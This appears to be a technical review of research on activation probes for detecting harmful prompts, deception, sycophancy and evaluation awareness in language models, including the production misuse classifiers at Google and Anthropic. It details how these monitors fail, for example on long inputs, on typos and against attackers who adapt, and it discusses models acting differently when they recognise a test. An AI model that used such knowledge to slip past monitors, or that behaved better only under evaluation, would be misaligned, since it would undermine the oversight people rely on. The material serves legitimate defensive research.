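In leave-one-dataset-out testing, researchers train a probe on all but one of their datasets, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each dataset. *When Benchmarks Lie* used this procedure to test classifiers of malicious prompts. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, applied it to five kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B, using 29 public datasets with 168,440 prompts. About a third of the prompts are malicious, such as jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that a model processes). The rest are ordinary requests, emails and coding exercises.

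The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.998 with a random split of all the data. The table shows how the probes did on datasets left out of training. AUROC can be computed only for the seven datasets that contain both classes.

| Probe | Mean AUROC within the seven datasets | AUROC with the seven pooled | Accuracy over all 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 0.814 | 0.796 | 77.5% |
| Linear, average of last 16 tokens | 0.863 | 0.845 | 80.0% |
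| MLP, average over all tokens | 0.844 | 0.747 | 79.8% |
| Learned weighting of all tokens (attention) | 0.918 | 0.810 | 81.0% |
| Maximum over all tokens (MultiMax) | 0.879 | 0.839 | 82.1% |

Even the best mean AUROC, 0.918, is far below 0.998. Labelling every prompt harmless would be 67.6% accurate, so the accuracies are less impressive than they look.

The score on the random split is high partly because the label depends heavily on which dataset a prompt came from, a confound that random splitting does not remove. A classifier that recognised only the source dataset, and answered with that dataset's more common label, would be about 93% accurate.

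All five probes flagged at least 97% of the conversations in APIGen-MT, a dataset that contains only harmless conversations in which a model uses software tools. One possible reason is that several of the attack datasets also involve tools. Neither the linear probe nor MultiMax seems to have learned to tell harmful tool use from harmless tool use. The linear probe caught every attack in InjecAgent, a set of malicious tool calls, but it also flagged 93% of the harmless tool requests in another dataset, xLAM. MultiMax flagged almost none of the xLAM requests but caught only 7% of the InjecAgent attacks.

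A dataset left out of training can still share texts with the training data. David and colleagues list the same online repository as the source of two of their coding datasets, so when one is left out, some of its texts may remain in the other. All five probes were at least 99% accurate on both datasets.

### Scores that are not comparable between datasets

The MLP probe ranks prompts fairly well within each dataset but much worse when the datasets are pooled. Pooling can lower the AUROC even if the ranking within each dataset is perfect. Suppose that in one dataset the malicious prompts score 5 and 6 and the harmless ones 3 and 4, while in another the malicious prompts score 1 and 2 and the harmless ones −1 and 0. Each dataset has an AUROC of 1, but the pooled AUROC is 0.75 because the harmless prompts in the first dataset score higher than the malicious ones in the second.

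Pooling lowered the AUROC by 0.018 for both linear probes, by 0.097 for the MLP and by 0.108 for the attention probe. David and colleagues conclude that non-linear probes preserve the ranking of examples within a dataset, but that the scale of their scores differs between datasets. They don't test why. Adding a constant vector to every activation shifts all of a linear probe's scores equally, but it can switch an MLP's hidden units on or off, which changes the spread of the scores as well as their average.

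Retraining may account for some of the loss. Each of the seven datasets has its own probe, trained on the other 28. Penalised logistic regression has a single best solution, so its seven probes should be similar, whereas an MLP can reach a different solution each time. A deployed detector would avoid this variation because it would use one trained probe. But it would also use one threshold for all inputs, so the attention probe's lead within datasets may help little in practice.

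### Ordinary typing errors

David and colleagues also tested whether probes still work on prompts with typing errors. They made up to five small changes to each prompt, such as replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or a question mark with a full stop. On average, they changed 3.3 characters per prompt, mostly near the end.

The linear probe's AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but at a threshold that allows 1% false alarms, the share of malicious prompts it caught fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it can stay high even when detection drops sharply at the strict thresholds a detector needs.

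The probe is vulnerable to typos at the end of the prompt because it uses only the last token. A typo rotated the activation at the misspelt token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but ten tokens later the change was less than 15% as large. A few errors at the end therefore have little effect on probes that combine many tokens. Misspelling every second word affects these probes more because it changes activations throughout the prompt.

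| Probe | Change in share caught, a few errors near the end | Change, every second word misspelt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | −12.0 points | −6.9 points |
| Linear, average of last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| MLP, average over all tokens | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Attention | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| MultiMax | −0.5 | −3.9 |

An MLP that used only the last token lost 12.5 points when the errors were near the end, about the same as the linear probe, so extra capacity didn't help.

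Training the linear probe on misspelt prompts reduced its loss from 12.0 to 3.7 points. Adding a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message, and training and reading the probe at the end of that text, reduced the loss to 0.6. This resembles Tillman and Mossing's prompted probes, except that the added text contains no question about the property to be detected. It mainly moves the position where the probe is read away from the typos.

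Typos reduce detection much less than a new data source does. On the seven left-out datasets with both classes, the linear probe caught an average of 38.9% of malicious prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate, even with correct spelling and a threshold fitted to each dataset. The added text raised this average to 47.2% but did not make the probe more robust to typos on these datasets. Typos near the end lowered the detection rate by 4.5 points with the added text, compared with 3.5 points without it.

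### Changing one thing at a time

A new dataset usually differs from the old one in topic, style and how its wrong answers were written, so a drop in AUROC doesn't show which difference caused it. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tried to separate these differences. They took 500 questions, each with its correct answer and one wrong answer, from MedQA, a dataset based on American medical licensing exams. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote each question and answer in four styles. The clinical-note version of one full textbook question is "Most common etiology R-sided HF?"

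The probes were logistic regressions trained on textbook wording to tell correct answers from wrong ones. The study used four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and the table gives averages over them.

| Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Textbook wording, new questions | 0.775 |
| Patient's wording | 0.728 |
| Colloquial wording | 0.696 |
| Clinical-note wording | 0.631 |
| Medical specialties left out of training | 0.753 |
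| MMLU-medical, another exam set | 0.65 |
| MedMCQA, from Indian medical entrance exams | 0.561 |

The specialty result comes from separate probes, which scored 0.784 on their own specialties and only 0.03 lower on new ones. The main probe's score fell by an average of 0.095 on the three new styles. On MedMCQA it fell by 0.21, which removed most of the probe's advantage over chance.

Mishra and colleagues conclude that the probes are largely robust to style but not to a change of dataset. The way they chose layers exaggerates this contrast. For each style, they reported the layer that did best on that style's test data, but for the other exams they kept the layer that did best on textbook wording. When they used only textbook data to choose the layer for the styles too, the average loss rose to 0.160, which is more than the 0.12 loss on MMLU-medical but less than the loss on MedMCQA.

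The wording of the answers seems to matter more than the style of the questions in the probe's failure on MedMCQA. When Claude rewrote 100 of the dataset's short questions as longer cases like those in MedQA and left the answers unchanged, the AUROC stayed at 0.56. It rose to 0.727 when Claude also rewrote the answers in textbook style.

### Who wrote the text

The score may have risen to 0.727 because rewriting makes an answer's meaning clearer to the model, or because the probe learned how Claude tends to phrase wrong answers and responded to the same phrasing in the rewritten MedMCQA items. Mishra and colleagues mention an artefact in which the rewriting expanded the wrong answers, and they treat 0.727 as an upper bound on transfer.

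A *text-only baseline* is a classifier that uses only features of the text, such as its length or words, and none of the model's activations. If it predicts the labels well, a probe could score well by using the same features. The baseline does not predict the labels well for most of Marks and Tegmark's truth datasets.

Mishra and colleagues ran a simple version of this test on questions that patients had posted on Reddit. Claude extracted a correct claim from a doctor's reply to each question, then changed it as little as possible to make it false. Word count predicted which claim was false with an AUROC of only 0.51. On the same pairs, the probes scored 0.695 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.680 for Llama-3-8B, so the probes for these two models must use something besides length. The probe for Gemma-2-2B scored 0.542, which was consistent with chance.

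The style experiment gave a similar average loss, 0.079, when repeated with Gemini 3 Flash as the rewriter, so the result probably doesn't depend on Claude. But the training and test texts again came from the same rewriter, so the experiment doesn't show whether a probe trained on Claude's wording would work on Gemini's.

In all these tests, the probed model read the answers rather than generating them. A model often assigns low probability to wrong answers that someone else wrote, so a probe can separate right from wrong partly by text probability. A lie detector that judges the model's own output may lose this signal, because any wrong answer there was probable enough for the model to generate. A developer can check for this by labelling a sample of the model's own answers and testing the probe on them.

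As another comparison, Mishra and colleagues asked each model whether an answer was correct and measured the probability it gave to "Yes". This worked about as well as the probe for the two larger models, and its score fell less on new styles, by 0.063 on average. The probe's remaining advantage is small, since both methods need only one pass through the model.

### Difference in means on clinical notes

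The medical study also compared logistic regression and difference-in-means probes at two positions in the text. The AUROCs below are averages over the four models.

| Wording | Last question token, logistic regression | Last question token, difference in means | First answer token, logistic regression | First answer token, difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.776 | 0.754 | 0.780 | 0.708 |
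| Patient's | 0.737 | 0.723 | 0.662 | 0.669 |
| Colloquial | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.598 | 0.653 |
| Clinical note | 0.673 | 0.731 | 0.566 | 0.685 |

At the last question token, the methods score similarly on every style except clinical notes, where difference in means scores higher in all four models, by 0.033 to 0.112. The three lower rows include questions whose textbook version was in the training data. On new questions alone, difference in means leads by an average of 0.070 on clinical notes.

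Mishra and colleagues suggest that the L2 penalty makes logistic regression rely too much on the textbook data, but a penalty that is too weak is a more likely cause. In theory, too strong a penalty would make logistic regression agree with difference-in-means. The study used scikit-learn's default strength with 800 training texts in several thousand dimensions, and that default was far too weak for Tillman and Mossing's plain probe.

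These results look more like the earlier two-dimensional example in which a nuisance feature changes direction than like sampling noise alone. Noise should also hurt logistic regression on new textbook questions, but that method did slightly better there. Corrections that logistic regression learned on textbook prose may add errors on telegraphic notes. Results at the first answer token fit this explanation even better, since logistic regression gains 0.07 there on textbook wording and loses 0.12 on clinical notes.

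The evidence is limited. Each AUROC on new questions comes from only 200 texts and is uncertain by about ±0.06. The four models also saw the same questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent experiments would be. Repeating the comparison at several penalty strengths would test the explanation directly. If the explanation is right, a stronger penalty should raise the AUROC on clinical notes and eventually lower it on textbook wording.

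A developer who expects clinical notes can also include some in the training data. Probes trained on the same number of questions, split equally among all four styles, gained an average of 0.061 on the three new styles and lost at most 0.033 on textbook wording.

### When the format stays the same

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained five probes on Llama-3.1-8B for each of three behaviours: deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). The probes combined difference in means or logistic regression with different ways of pooling tokens. The table gives the best result of the five in each test.

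| Training texts | New test texts | AUROC, same kind of text | AUROC, new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statements, after an instruction to be honest or deceptive | AI Liar: identical replies, different instructions | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| The same | Roleplaying: honest and deceptive replies to the same question | 1.000 | 0.706 |
| Single requests written by GPT-4o, with high or low stakes | Real conversations with several turns | 0.996 | 0.774 |
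| Replies to a professor's claims on four topics | The same template, with arithmetic | 0.976 | 0.879 |

The two deception tests show how much the construction of the data matters. In the training data and AI Liar, the assistant's words are the same in both classes, and only the preceding situation determines whether they are deceptive. In Roleplaying, the situation is the same and the words differ. A probe that detects an instruction or incentive to deceive would therefore pass AI Liar but have little signal to detect in Roleplaying. AI Liar also has only 27 scenarios.

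A confound may explain much of the sycophancy result. All the sycophantic replies agree with the user, but only 29% of the non-sycophantic training replies do, in cases where the user was right. A probe that detected only agreement would rank the sycophantic reply higher in 71% of pairs and tie in the rest, for an AUROC of 0.855. If the proportion is similar in the arithmetic set, the best probe's 0.879 is barely higher than an agreement detector would score. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not test for this shortcut. One could test for it by comparing sycophantic replies only with non-sycophantic replies that also agree with the user.

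They attribute their low scores on Roleplaying and the real conversations mainly to the size of their model, since earlier probes on 70-billion-parameter models scored about 0.96 on both. For high stakes, size explains only a small part of the gap, because in earlier results they cite, the same kind of probe scored 0.887 on an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.916 on a 70-billion-parameter one. Other differences, such as the smaller training set, may matter more.

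Neither training method was consistently better on new texts. With averaging over tokens, logistic regression scored 0.774 on the real conversations, compared with 0.737 for difference in means, but a last-token difference-in-means probe was best on the arithmetic. The advantage of difference in means on clinical notes therefore does not hold for all new data.

### Transfer without a shared feature

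A probe can have a good AUROC on a new dataset without detecting the same feature as a probe trained on that dataset. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained probes to separate rhetorical questions from genuine ones in Twitter and Reddit posts, using two models with 32 and 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on posts from one site had an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.8 on posts from the other.

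The directions from the two sites nevertheless had a cosine similarity of only about 0.2 to 0.4. When both probes scored the same posts, they often shared less than a third of their top 20%, whereas two random selections would share a fifth. This corresponds to an overlap below 0.2, measured as the number of shared posts divided by the number that either probe selected.

The highest-scoring Reddit posts suggest how the two probes differed. The probe trained on Reddit gave high scores to long arguments in which a rhetorical question introduces the next point. The probe trained on Twitter gave high scores to brief interjections such as "Wait, what?", and one of its top three posts was a genuine request for information.

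The rank correlation between the two probes' scores was often around 0.5. If the probes shared only the label, Gaussian scores with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.8 would have a correlation of only about 0.2, so the probes probably have some features in common. But a user who reviews only the highest-scoring posts would still see quite different posts depending on the probe's training data.

### Detecting whether a prompt is a test

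Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, safety evaluations may make it seem safer than it is. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) looked for this distinction in the activations of Llama-3.3-70B.

Their main probe used a difference in means and was trained much like Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe. The training texts asked the model questions such as whether it knew it was being evaluated, and the researchers subtracted the average activation for "No" from the average for "Yes". They scored each new prompt by averaging the probe's output over all tokens. On a collection of prompts from tests and from real use, the probe had an AUROC of 0.816.

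| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.816 |
| Number of special characters | 0.598 |
| Prompt length | 0.584 |
| Random direction, same layer | 0.517 |

These controls are useful but lenient. The researchers chose the probe's layer from 80 candidates by its AUROC on the same prompts, but tested the random directions only at that layer. A fairer control would also pick the best layer for each random direction, as Sadhu and colleagues did.

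The results rule out length or special characters as the whole explanation, but not format in general, because these are only two of many possible clues. If the clues are Gaussian and independent, about 15 as weak as these would together reach 0.816. A text-only classifier trained on words and layout would have far more than 15 available.

The prompts with extreme scores give some reason to suspect that the probe responds to format. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the prompts their probe classified as tests were often more structured, and that it sometimes classified real users' maths questions as tests. In three of four deception benchmarks, the probe classified 81% to 100% of the prompts as tests. This may be because the model represents these benchmarks as artificial, as the researchers suggest, or only because their layout resembles that of other benchmarks.

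Steering gave little evidence that the model uses the probes' directions. Telling the model to do badly on a test of hazardous knowledge cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding the directions to the activations recovered less than 5% of the loss, whereas adding text about being in deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. The steering result isn't conclusive, because the researchers scaled each direction to length 1 and tried strengths only up to 1, which may have been too weak to affect the model.

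Better evidence would come from contrast pairs that put a real request into a benchmark's format and a benchmark question into a casual message. The probe's scores would depend on the layout if it detects format, but should depend on any remaining evidence of a test if it detects evaluation awareness.

### Which changes do most damage, and how to find the cause

The studies use different tasks and models, so their performance losses are only roughly comparable. In the medical study, replacing the topic did the least damage. The largest losses came when the two classes in the new data were built differently. This fits the theory, because building the classes differently can remove or reverse confounds, which hurts any probe that relies on them, including a difference-in-means probe.

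Different checks expose different problems, and each can miss something.

| Check | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain with shuffled labels | memorised training examples | every confound, since shuffling breaks its link to the label too |
| Leave out a whole dataset | reliance on recognising the source | a confound that all the datasets share |
| Train a classifier on the text alone | clues in length, wording or layout | clues too subtle for the chosen classifier |
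| Rewrite one aspect of the text | which aspect the probe depends on | habits that the rewriter adds to one class |
| Choose the best random direction over all layers | a score that is high only because the classes are easy to separate or the layer choice was favourable | a confound that the trained probe finds and random directions don't |
| Compare two probes' rankings of the same texts | different features behind similar AUROCs | a confound that both probes use |

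Training probes on shuffled labels can help show that the real labels are related to something in the activations, but not that the probes detect correctness. In the medical study, probes trained on shuffled labels had an average AUROC of 0.488, which Mishra and colleagues take as confirmation that the real probes detect correctness. But if wrong answers were longer, a probe for length would pass the same check.

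A text-only baseline is more informative when it goes through the same transfer test as the probe. If both do well on familiar data and fall to chance on a new source, the probe may have learned little beyond surface clues. If only the baseline falls to chance, those clues don't explain the probe's accuracy on the new source.

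## Probes in deployed systems

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both published accounts of probes built to screen live traffic for dangerous requests. Google DeepMind's tests include very long inputs, which the public datasets mostly lacked. A probe that works well on short prompts can miss almost every harmful request in prompts of several hundred thousand tokens.

### Why developers use probes

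A developer can use a second language model to screen conversations, but this is expensive. In a 2025 study of classifiers that reuse activations, Cunningham and colleagues report that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet.

A probe needs far less computation than a separate classifier because it reuses activations the model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model with 46 layers and $d$ = 4,096. A linear probe that uses every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

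### Google's probes for cyber misuse

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are difficult to detect because they closely resemble common defensive ones, such as asking the model to check code for vulnerabilities. The findings informed the probes Google now runs in Gemini.

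The researchers deliberately made the test data different from the training data.

| Prompts | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | yes | yes | yes |
| Short attacks | yes | yes | yes |
| Harmless short questions about security | yes | no | yes |
| Harmless conversations about security | yes | no | yes |
| Attacks that develop over several turns | yes | no | yes |
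| Ordinary long prompts | no | no | yes |
| Long attacks | no | no | yes |
| Attacks rewritten to avoid detection (two sets) | no | no | yes |

Even the ordinary short prompts differ between sets: those in the training set come from one Google product, and the user traffic in the validation and test sets comes from another. The validation set has no coding prompts, while the test set has only coding prompts. The ordinary long prompts average more than 900,000 tokens, most of them code from software repositories. In the long attacks, a harmful request comes before the code, after it, or just before the last repository.

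To compare probes, Kramár and colleagues combine the error rates $e_i$ on the separate datasets into one weighted error:

$$E = \frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

For each probe, the researchers chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error on the validation data, then kept it fixed for the test. The weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. False alarms on ordinary prompts have the largest weight because nearly all real traffic is harmless.

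| Classifier | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 6.18% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 5.35% |
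| Rolling attention | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 2.04% |

Kramár and colleagues also describe an MLP probe that averages over tokens. They report that MultiMax handles long inputs better, but their main results don't include separate figures for the MLP probe.

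The weighted errors in the last column match the individual error rates only if missed attacks have a weight of 2, not the stated 5. A weight of 5 would reverse the order of the linear probe that averages (12.3% error) and the one that uses a moving average (8.5%). Gemini 2.5 Flash would still have the lowest error, at 3.1%. Kramár and colleagues write that one variant of the rolling attention probe outperforms all the language models they tested, but its published error is 2.50%, higher than Flash's 2.04%.

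### Why averaging fails on long inputs

Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens, each with a probe score of 4, and every other token in the prompt scores −1. The probe flags a prompt if its overall score is above 0.

In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average score is 1.5, so the probe flags the prompt. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the same request raises the average by less than 0.0003, from −1 to about −0.9997. The activations still contain a clear signal at the harmful tokens, but averaging removes almost all of it. No threshold can fix this in practice, because the average scores of ordinary long prompts will differ by much more than 0.0003.

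An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one. It first passes each activation through a small MLP, which gives a vector $y_j$ for token $j$. With a single attention head, its score is

$$\frac{\sum_j e^{q\cdot y_j}\,(v\cdot y_j)}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot y_j}},$$

where $v$ determines each token's score and $q$ determines its weight. Training can make the weights larger for suspicious tokens. If $q\cdot y_j$ is 5 higher for the harmful tokens in the example, each of them has about 148 times the weight of an ordinary token. In the short prompt, the harmful tokens have 99% of the total weight. In the long one, they have only 0.8%, because there are 18,000 ordinary tokens for each harmful one.

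| Way of combining tokens | Score, 100 tokens | Score, 900,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.5 | −0.9997 |
| Softmax-weighted average | 3.97 | −0.96 |
| Maximum | 4 | 4 |

The weighted average is positive in the long prompt only if the gap in $q\cdot y_j$ is at least 8.4. Training only on short prompts does little to produce such a large gap. Kramár and colleagues say that softmax weighting causes too many false alarms on long inputs, but in their results the attention probe had no false alarms on long prompts and missed 88% of long attacks.

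MultiMax takes the maximum over tokens instead:

$$\sum_h \max_j\,(v_h\cdot y_j).$$

Each head $h$ in MultiMax has its own vector $v_h$ and contributes the score of its highest-scoring token. Adding harmless code to a prompt can't lower this maximum, so the harmful request isn't diluted, but the extra tokens can raise the maximum. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens would set off a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens would do so 59% of the time. MultiMax missed only 0.4% of long attacks, but it flagged 7.8% of ordinary long prompts. A version with 20 heads flagged 82% of them.

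The other two methods smooth the scores before taking the maximum. The moving-average probe, which comes from Anthropic's 2025 study, updates a running score at each token,

$$m_j = 0.5\,s_j + 0.5\,m_{j-1},$$

and uses the highest value of $m_j$. A single odd token therefore counts for only half its score. This was not enough smoothing for Google's data, where the probe flagged 13.6% of ordinary long prompts and 75% of harmless conversations about security. The rolling attention probe computes a softmax-weighted average within each window of ten tokens, then takes the maximum over windows. Harmless text can dilute a request only within its window, and one odd token is less likely to cause a false alarm.

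### What validation data did not reveal

Kramár and colleagues saw at most mild overfitting on their validation data, even after 1,000 passes through a training set of 3,175 prompts. The failure on long inputs is therefore unlikely to come from sampling noise. It also doesn't require a confound, because a probe with a good direction can still fail because of how it combines tokens. The validation set contained only short prompts, so the problem could not show up there.

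Training on long prompts also solves the problem, but it costs 22 times as much because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory. The attention probe trained on long prompts had an error of 2.38%, only slightly lower than the 2.64% of the rolling attention probe, which was trained without any.

An automated search produced a similar design. The researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to try about 2,500 kinds of probe. The best one also takes maximums over tokens and had an error of 2.53%. But the search used some long prompts to score the candidates, so this result is weaker evidence of generalisation from short inputs to long ones.

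The linear probes may look worse here than they should. On 12 public datasets, a linear probe trained with the same settings had a median AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.944 for Kantamneni and colleagues' logistic regression on the same tasks. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to settings they had tuned for much larger probes. Better training would probably help with short attacks, but averaging over 900,000 tokens would still dilute a short request. The attention probe's median was 0.975, so its advantage over a well-trained linear probe was much smaller on data without a shift.

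### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

A *cascade* uses a cheap classifier for most inputs and an expensive one for the rest. In Google's version, the probe's score $s$ decides the clear cases, and two thresholds mark off the uncertain ones:

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases}\text{harmless} & \text{if } s \le \tau_1\\ \text{the language model's answer} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s < \tau_2\\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } s \ge \tau_2.\end{cases}$$

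If the language model uses compute $c$ per prompt and a share $f$ of prompts have probe scores between the thresholds, the cascade uses about $fc$ per prompt, since the probe takes negligible compute. One can choose the thresholds by first sending every prompt to the language model, then assigning prompts to the probe from the two ends of its score range, beginning with whichever end adds less error for each call saved.

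Letting the probe decide sometimes reduces the error, because the probe can be right where the language model is wrong. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues give the share of prompts sent to Flash at the cascade's best setting as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. They varied the thresholds on the test data, which slightly favours the cascade. Most of the confidence intervals also overlap, so the improvement in accuracy is much less well established than the saving in cost.

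### Anthropic's classifiers

In Anthropic's 2025 study, Cunningham and colleagues found the same problem with averaging. They trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them asking about biological weapons. The probe that averaged over the prompt did worse than a separate classifier that used 0.6% of the main model's compute. Taking the highest moving average instead, with the same trained weights, made the probe match a classifier about 2% of the main model's size, as mentioned earlier.

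The moving-average probe needed a strong L2 penalty on its weights because scores for individual tokens vary much more than their average, which could cause numerical problems under a weaker penalty. After standardising the activations, the researchers used a strength of 10,000 for this probe and 100 for probes that read only the last token.

Performance on data similar to the training data also poorly predicted performance on new data. Classifiers made by retraining only the last layers of the large model had a much higher loss on the familiar data than fully retrained classifiers that did equally well on the new data. Cunningham and colleagues think the large model's existing representations help the partly retrained classifiers generalise.

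This study's cascade has a single threshold. The first stage clears prompts that score below it and passes the rest to the largest classifier. If the first stage uses 0.1% as much compute as the main model and passes 5% of harmless prompts to a classifier that uses as much as the main model, screening harmless prompts takes an average of 5.1% of the main model's compute. With the moving-average probe as the first stage, the researchers could reduce the compute used for screening more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. Their compute figures for probes are illustrative because the true ones depend on confidential details of the model.

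*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a later system that detects requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its linear probe uses activations from all layers and gives a new score after every token, so the system can stop a reply partway through. Scoring every token makes training harder because the labels apply to whole conversations. If two conversations begin with the same harmless text and only one becomes harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared beginning.

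To avoid this, the researchers average the scores over the last 16 tokens, which gives $\bar z_t$, and weight the loss at each position:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_t w_t\,\ell(y, \bar z_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}},$$

where $\ell$ is the logistic loss. A position with a score of −5 has about 22,000 times less weight than one with a score of 5. The probe can therefore call the shared beginning harmless at almost no cost, provided that it gives a high score once the harmful part starts. In a harmless conversation, any high score has a large weight and a large loss, which discourages false alarms.

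With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats, the probe let through about 1.4% of attacks in a collection of about 7,000 exchanges. It did almost as well as a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Using fewer layers made it worse. The probe's errors overlapped less with the Haiku classifier's than another language model's errors did, so combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone. The researchers cut these exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so the results don't show whether the probe would work on inputs as long as Google's.

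In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and escalates the suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. The system then decides using both scores, weighted 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for Haiku.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% |
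| Small language model, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then probe and language model combined | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The last row comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, in which the system scored real traffic. The probe escalated about 5.5% of that traffic, and fewer than 1% of the escalated exchanges ended in a refusal. Anthropic says the system adds about 1% in computation, down from 23.7% for its original classifiers.

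Cunningham and colleagues compare the probe's 0.05% refusal rate with the original system's 0.38%, but the probe's rate is slightly higher than those in the second and third rows. The probe's clear advantage is therefore that it needs less compute. Both companies' systems remain vulnerable to deliberate evasion. Paid testers found one serious weakness in Anthropic's system in about 198,000 attempts, and Google's researchers say their methods do little against attackers who adapt.

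### Later deployments and what remains unknown

Anthropic has since extended probes to cyber misuse. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the company was deploying them to monitor Claude's activations as it generates responses, and expected some friction for legitimate security researchers. According to Cyber Security News, Anthropic introduced six new cyber misuse probes with Claude Opus 4.6. *Section 3*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists probes that monitor three categories of cyber use, along with restrictions on who may use the model. None of these sources gives error rates for the probes.

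Outside researchers can't repeat the main experiments because the models' activations and most of the data are private. They also can't check whether the test prompts resemble what users send. Google deliberately included distribution shifts in its test, which makes it harder than a random split, but its researchers still had to decide which shifts to include.

Even the developers don't know how many real requests are harmful, so they can't tell from the refusal rate alone how many refusals are mistakes. A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million exchanges. If one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, only 10 per million are, and at least 490 of the refusals are mistakes. If one in 2,000 is harmful, all 500 could be correct.

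Missed attacks are even harder to count, because human review of a random sample of allowed exchanges is likely to find none if attacks are rare. If one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, a sample of 10,000 would contain at most 0.1 harmful exchanges on average, even if the detector missed every one. A developer who found none would therefore learn almost nothing about how many the detector misses.
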